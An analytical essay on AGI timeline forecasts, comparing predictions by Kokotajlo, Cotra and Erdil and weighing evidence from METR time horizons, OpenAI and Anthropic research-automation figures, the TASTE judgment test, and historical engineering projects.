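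Kokotajlo later said that the scenario was a thought experiment and that he had expected AGI about a year later than it described. He has since judged that some of the first stages came true a few months late and that AI had roughly reached the late-2025 stage. Superintelligence has not arrived, and the forecasters did not become as confident as their answers implied they would. Kokotajlo had said that he would give AGI by 2027 a 90% chance once AI reached that stage, but in November 2026 he and his colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. The stages came late and left less time, which explains part of the difference. The stages were also vague, as the other two complained.

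Kokotajlo and Erdil also found something they could bet on. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who doesn't write code, had many ideas for machine-learning experiments. He expected that within four years he could probably carry out most of them with AI assistants in place of engineers, while he designed the experiments and interpreted the results. By his account, Erdil thought this would probably not happen within 15 years. They proposed to stake their opinions on it. If it happened within four years, Erdil would move toward Kokotajlo's view; otherwise, Kokotajlo would move toward Erdil's.

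The four years end around late 2027. If "probably" meant 60% for both Kokotajlo and Erdil, and Erdil thought success was equally likely in each year, he would have given about a 13% chance to success within four years. Under those assumptions, success by late 2027 would favor Kokotajlo's view by nearly five to one, while failure would favor Erdil's by a little over two to one.

Kokotajlo looks more likely to win the bet. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time at certain software tasks that would take people years or even decades, but that need few new ideas and are easy to check. Experiments are harder to check, because a bug can produce a result that looks plausible. But the bet requires much less than automating a laboratory, to which the post gives a chance of just under 30% by the end of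 2028.

### Where the three stand now

Erdil has changed his forecast most. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) put the full automation of remote work about 20 years away. According to Patel, Erdil's median for full automation moved from about 2065 in the original dialogue to 2040 by November 2026, three years later.

Kokotajlo's median moved later during 2025 and then back again, and he now expects superintelligence in 2027. The gap between him and Erdil has narrowed. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will be better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Their odds differ by a factor of at least four, compared with 16 for AGI by 2027 in their original dialogue. They agreed that the difference was not huge and that either probability was high enough to require serious planning.

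Cotra, who now works at METR, said in early 2025 that her timelines had shortened substantially. In January 2026 she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated within the year and a 5% chance that AI would surpass top human experts, according to a summary of her Planned Obsolescence post. In August she still thought an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could happen by the end of the year.

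The original question is still open, but the ratios for each possible date are easy to calculate.

| AI can do 99% of the 2023 remote jobs in | Kokotajlo (4 years) | Cotra (13 years) | Erdil (40 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2027 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Late 2033 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Late 2040 | 4.25 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

In proportional terms, Kokotajlo's 2023 median will be the closest of the three if the milestone arrives before about 2031, Cotra's if it arrives between then and about 2046, and Erdil's if it arrives later. Erdil's current median is 2040, a date that would make Cotra's 2023 median the closest.

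## Which signs separate near completion from distant completion

Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil largely agreed on which events would be evidence that AGI was close. In 2017 Yudkowsky had argued that no event short of AGI itself would convince people in general.

### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm and Grace's reply

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* draws on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. Nobody reported it in five of the eight groups of three, although 98% of such groups would have included someone who did if each student had been as likely to report it as a student alone (1 − 0.25³). Of the students who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, 10% reported it.

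Yudkowsky thinks people in groups are afraid of looking panicky, and that each takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but when it rings, everybody knows at once that leaving won't be embarrassing. He expects the only signs of approaching AGI to be like smoke, in that somebody can always explain them away.

An impressive result in AI also suggests that the task was easier than people thought. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, researchers learned more about chess than about general intelligence. Researchers also judge the distance to AGI by how hard their work feels. It will always feel hard, because companies pay them to do what is difficult at the time.

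He also doubts that confident skeptics base their dates on any model of progress. At a conference where most of a panel of prominent researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked the panelists for the least impressive thing that AI definitely couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively, one with a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any and the other with a high score on a test of ambiguous sentences.

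His forecast has held up in part. He expected that respectable people wouldn't say AGI was even ten years off until the signs were blatant. Forecasters and company leaders now openly name dates one or two years away, so embarrassment no longer keeps them quiet. But the disagreement he predicted remains, since this spring the median LEAP expert said 2050. He also allowed for blatant signs shortly before AGI arrives, so if it arrives in 2027, today's openness will fit his forecast too.

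Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, disputed the metaphor in *Beyond fire alarms* (Grace, 2021), pointing out that even real fire alarms often fail to move people. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing as well. She thinks people usually come to accept a danger gradually, as evidence accumulates, discussion grows and a few individuals risk looking foolish. A newsletter summary posted under her essay lists climate change, the ozone hole and nuclear weapons among the risks that people took seriously without a single alarm to prompt them. One commenter replied that Chernobyl and COVID-19 show how badly this process can go, and Grace doubted that the process was obviously adequate for AGI.

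Grace's argument is mainly about when people will act, but if it is right, a forecaster can also learn from several weak signs without waiting for a decisive one. If a sign is twice as common in projects within five years of success as in other projects, seeing it doubles the odds that a project is that close. Someone who starts at 20% should move to 33% after one such sign and to 67% after three independent ones. Signs are rarely independent, though. For example, cheap tests tend to produce steady trends, so those two signs often appear together.

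### Six signs in eight projects

The table grades six possible signs in projects from the earlier sections, at a date before anyone knew the outcome.

| Project and date | Whole task done once in real conditions | Remaining problems can be listed | Steady trend tied to the goal | Announced dates coming closer | Fast, cheap tests | Builders and informed outsiders agree it is near | Wait that followed |
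|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight, December 1902 | No | Yes | Partly | No dates | Yes | No | 1 year |
| Nuclear reactor, summer 1942 | No | Yes | Yes | No public dates | Fairly | Outsiders didn't know | Under 6 months |
| Reused Falcon 9 booster, January 2015 | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | 2.2 years |
| Starship caught after orbit, June 2025 | No | Yes | No | No | Fast but costly | Partly | 17 months |
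| Driverless taxis in ten US cities, April 2016 | Single rides only | No | No public measure | No | No | No | About 10 years |
| Ignition at NIF, September 2012 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | 10 years |
| Breakeven in magnetic fusion, 1995 | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly | Over 30 years so far |
| 50 Shuttle flights a year, end of 1981 | One reflight | Partly | No | No | No | Unclear | Never happened |

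Doing the whole task once was a good sign that completion was near for Falcon 9, because SpaceX reused a booster 15 months after first landing one. The same sign was misleading for driverless cars, since Karpathy's perfect ride around Palo Alto came about 12 years before driverless taxis reached ten cities. The sign comes too late to help forecasters when the goal is itself a first success, as it was for the Wrights and Fermi.

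By December 1902 the Wrights could list what they still needed, down to the power and weight of the engine, and they flew a year later. The main problems at the National Ignition Facility (NIF) were also on a list by 2010, but ignition took 12 more years. The Wrights had measured how big their remaining problems were, while NIF's planners relied on simulations that turned out to be wrong.

Fermi's measurements of k, the neutron multiplication factor, were the ideal trend for judging how close he was to a self-sustaining chain reaction, because he knew k had to reach 1. The output of magnetic fusion machines had risen even more impressively by 1995, but it stopped rising when governments stopped building bigger machines.

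Between 1993 and 2013, fusion's receding completion dates were a fair warning that it was still far off. The same sign was misleading for Falcon 9 and Starship, whose dates kept slipping until shortly before SpaceX succeeded. None of the eight projects had public completion dates that moved closer, so these cases can't show whether such a change signals near completion. Fermi's private expectations did move closer after his doubts in 1939.

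Fast, cheap tests best distinguish the projects in the table that were near completion from those that were far from it. The Wrights' glides and SpaceX's practice landings were quick and cheap, while driverless-car companies needed millions of miles to find rare failures and each new magnetic fusion machine took years to build. Frequent flights don't guarantee success, however, since SpaceX has flown the Falcon 9 hundreds of times without making its upper stage reusable.

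When executives were optimistic about driverless cars and others in their industry were doubtful, the doubters were right to expect delay. The same kind of disagreement was misleading for Falcon 9, whose rivals still called reuse a dream two years before the first landing. Agreement can also mislead. In 2012, several outside reviewers of NIF shared the hope for ignition within a few years, but it took ten years.

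These cases can't validate a checklist. The grades are judgments made with the outcomes known, and the dates were also chosen that way, four shortly before a success and four at moments of false promise. If NIF's date were moved to August 2021, it would count as a project 16 months from success, even though its tests were still slow. With only eight projects, a sign could also fit by luck. A sign assigned by coin toss would have a 3.5% chance of sorting them with at most one mistake, and the chance that at least one of six such signs would do so is about 19%. The table is useful for suggesting questions about AGI, but not for estimating a probability.

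### Musk's record in three fields

A forecast can miss its date because the field is difficult or because of the forecaster's habits. Musk has made forecasts in three of the fields covered here, and comparing them helps to separate the two causes.

| Field | Delay ratios for Musk and his companies | Delay ratios for others |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | At least 5 (2015 promise), over 4 (2019 promise) | Christiano about 1.4, Brin 1.6, General Motors about 2 |
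| Rockets | 2.2 to about 4 for landing and reusing a booster, 14 for Starship reaching orbit | Space Shuttle's first flight about 1.4 |
| AI | At least 1.5 for his 2024 forecast | *AI 2027* about 1.1 to 1.4, Erdil on the Olympiad about 0.3, LEAP experts on a programming test 0.02 |

The field explains only part of Musk's error on driverless cars. Everyone in that row was late, but his ratios are two to three times those of the others.

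Musk's AI forecasts have run late, while many other forecasters expected slower progress than occurred, which points to his habits more than to the field. His ratio is lower for AI than for cars mainly because he made the AI forecast only in 2024, and the ratio is still rising. The comparison with other forecasters is rough, since he was predicting AI smarter than any person and most of them were predicting test results. His deadlines were also short, which inflates ratios. Still, it is consistent to discount Musk's AI dates heavily without discounting everyone else's as much.

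### What METR's time horizons measure

AGI has nothing as clear as Fermi's k, but the time horizon is the measure that forecasters use most. For METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. A standard curve for this is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

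Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has an 80% horizon of about 7 hours and a 99% horizon of 16 minutes. A model can therefore have a long 50% horizon and still fail often on short tasks.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Ziegler, Barnes and Chan, 2025) introduced a measure of how long a task AI models can complete. The leading models then managed around 110 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

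Growth has also sped up. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically and 135 days that year. Kinniment and colleagues now put it at about 110 days, or roughly tenfold growth a year. A post from early 2026, *METR time horizons*, had already reported tenfold growth but predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, because companies would soon be using a sizable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and could no longer increase that share so quickly. The slowdown hasn't appeared yet.

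If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a month of full-time work (167 hours) in about September 2027, a year (2,000 hours) in autumn 2028 and a century (200,000 hours) in autumn 2030. Nobody knows which length would amount to AGI, but on this trend the horizon would grow from a month to a century in only about three years. If the doubling time returned to seven months, the horizon would reach a century in 2034.

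Errors in the human times have a fairly small effect on forecast dates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons after allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks whose times METR had to estimate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace that would shift the date for reaching a given horizon by only about four months. One untested possibility is that METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong as well.

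A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans also doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the earlier growth in time horizons thus required little improvement in AI, but the best models have long since passed that range.

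A more serious limit is the kind of work METR can score. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) noted that the original tasks all involved software engineering or research, and that AI's abilities vary greatly between types of task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration on several measures, apparently starting with the reasoning models of 2024. It also cautioned that progress may have accelerated less on work that is harder to check, because reinforcement learning needs a clear signal of success.

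METR has begun to test models on hard-to-check tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below" it a year ago. Matt Putz, who worked on the report, still expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

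### Research tasks at OpenAI and Anthropic

The companies' own records cover real work, so they are messier than METR's tests but closer to the goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) uses an AI classifier that looks at the tasks researchers handed to coding agents, estimates how long each would have taken a person and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out cases where the outcome is uncertain.

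The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October the agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A second OpenAI report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), gives 23% for March. It also shows that the agents' success rate varies widely by task, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

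The odds of success nearly tripled in those seven months. If the odds kept growing at that rate, the agents would complete 99% of tasks of this length by about mid-2029. But the mix of tasks will change. Researchers tend to hand over harder work as the agents improve, which lowers the success rate, and may hold back tasks they expect the agents to fail, which raises it.

In the six months before the September report, researchers still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had met its target, set a year earlier, of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. The intern was supposed to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Meeting the target on time gives a delay ratio of about 1, better than nearly every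 target in the earlier sections. But OpenAI set the criterion and judged the result, and the frequent interventions on much shorter tasks suggest that the criterion was not demanding. OpenAI's next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, will be a better test.

The writer Ramez Naam thinks these OpenAI records refute forecasts based on METR's chart. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) extrapolates METR's results using a combined index of benchmarks and gets a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models on 1 September. That is 133 times his estimate from OpenAI's records, so that estimate must be about 12 minutes.

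The gap is real but probably smaller than that. METR measured an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May, about 15 times OpenAI's figure. At a 50% success rate the gap is about tenfold, because a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of somewhat under three hours, compared with METR's 27 hours. Some of the tasks that researchers delegate may also be impossible, as Naam discusses, and if more than a fifth were, no agent could reach 80%. Still, benchmark tasks are tidier than real work, and anyone who uses METR's horizons to forecast the automation of research has to allow for the difference.

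In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised the work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it is in effect a self-assessment, and what counts as leading is also a matter of judgment. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026) reports that figure for code contributions from a securities filing, but writing code is a much lower bar than leading the work.

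Neither figure translates directly into faster research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. People can also work faster with AI on the parts they still lead, which may explain why the AI Futures Project estimates a higher speedup of 1.7. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated a graph of how much of Anthropic's research was automated at various levels and got late 2027 for AI that could replace the best human researchers. That extrapolation relies on the short record the company has published, and Farmer and Lafond's work on cost trends suggests that slopes estimated from short records are very uncertain.

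METR provided an outside check, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about what it meant. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That is encouraging for those who expect AGI soon, but NIF's planners underestimated their obstacles until they ran into them.

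### Can AI tell good research from bad?

Choosing what to work on is hard to score because the results of a choice may take years to appear. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. Very little of what the agents write is high-level planning.

Baig, Joren and Benton tested this kind of judgment in *TASTE* (August 2026) by asking AI models which was better in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for humans. Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026). Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

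The results don't show that models got worse between August and November. With 92 independent pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95 of 100 attempts. The August score was therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and a later score near 50% could reflect much the same ability with worse luck. The gap between 60% and 77% is too large for luck alone to explain.

The test is also limited because it measures agreement with experts, who disagree among themselves and may be wrong about which proposals would succeed. It covers only AI safety, and judging a written proposal is only one part of choosing research. Still, the newest models' rapid improvement in mathematics and coding does not appear on this test.

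### Reading the signs for AGI

The clearest signs of near completion are the steady growth in time horizons and the speed of testing. Time horizons have grown for years and are now growing faster. In coding and mathematics, a computer can check thousands of attempts in the time a driverless car needs to meet one rare situation. At OpenAI, the average number of experiments among researchers who ran any reached a record in August 2026, although the company also had much more computing power than before.

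Neither sign covers all mental work. TASTE and METR's evaluation-design task concern judgments that a computer can't check, and progress on those is slower or unclear. The tests are also getting expensive. OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 by October. If progress depends on this spending, the trend could stop when funding stops, as it did for magnetic fusion.

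Many forecast dates for AGI have moved earlier since 2023, which didn't happen with the public dates for any of the eight projects. This removes one argument for heavily discounting AGI forecasts, that their dates keep moving later. But nobody has shown that dates moving earlier are a sign of success, and many forecasters moved theirs after reading the same METR report.

Builders and informed outsiders don't agree that AGI is near. They come closest to agreeing on whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, which METR concluded it was after seeing the company's internal evidence. But within two weeks of each other in November, Naam and Mowshowitz published opposite conclusions about how close superintelligence is, and Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking the evidence that might settle the matter. Similar disagreement preceded both the long wait for driverless taxis and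 the short wait for reusable boosters.

The remaining problems with AGI are easy to name, including unreliability on short tasks, the need for human help on long ones and poor judgment about research. But nobody can say how much improvement each problem needs, or whether solving all of them would be enough. That makes AGI look more like NIF in 2012 than the Wrights' airplane in 1902.

Whether AI has already done the whole task once depends on how AGI is defined. Yudkowsky wrote that leading researchers were waiting for signs such as an AI that seems smart in conversation, and a later commenter asked whether ChatGPT was therefore already AGI. Under LEAP's definition, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation, the answer is clearly no.

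The same problem affects the time horizon. If AGI means doing any software project that takes a person a month, METR's trend gives a date in 2027. If it means LEAP's standard, the length of software tasks AI can complete can't show when AI will meet it, because the standard also covers lawyers, managers and teachers. METR, OpenAI and Anthropic measure mostly software and AI research. To judge how close LEAP's version of AGI is, somebody would have to measure how much of the work in those other occupations AI can complete unaided in real conditions, and repeat the measurement often enough to see a trend.
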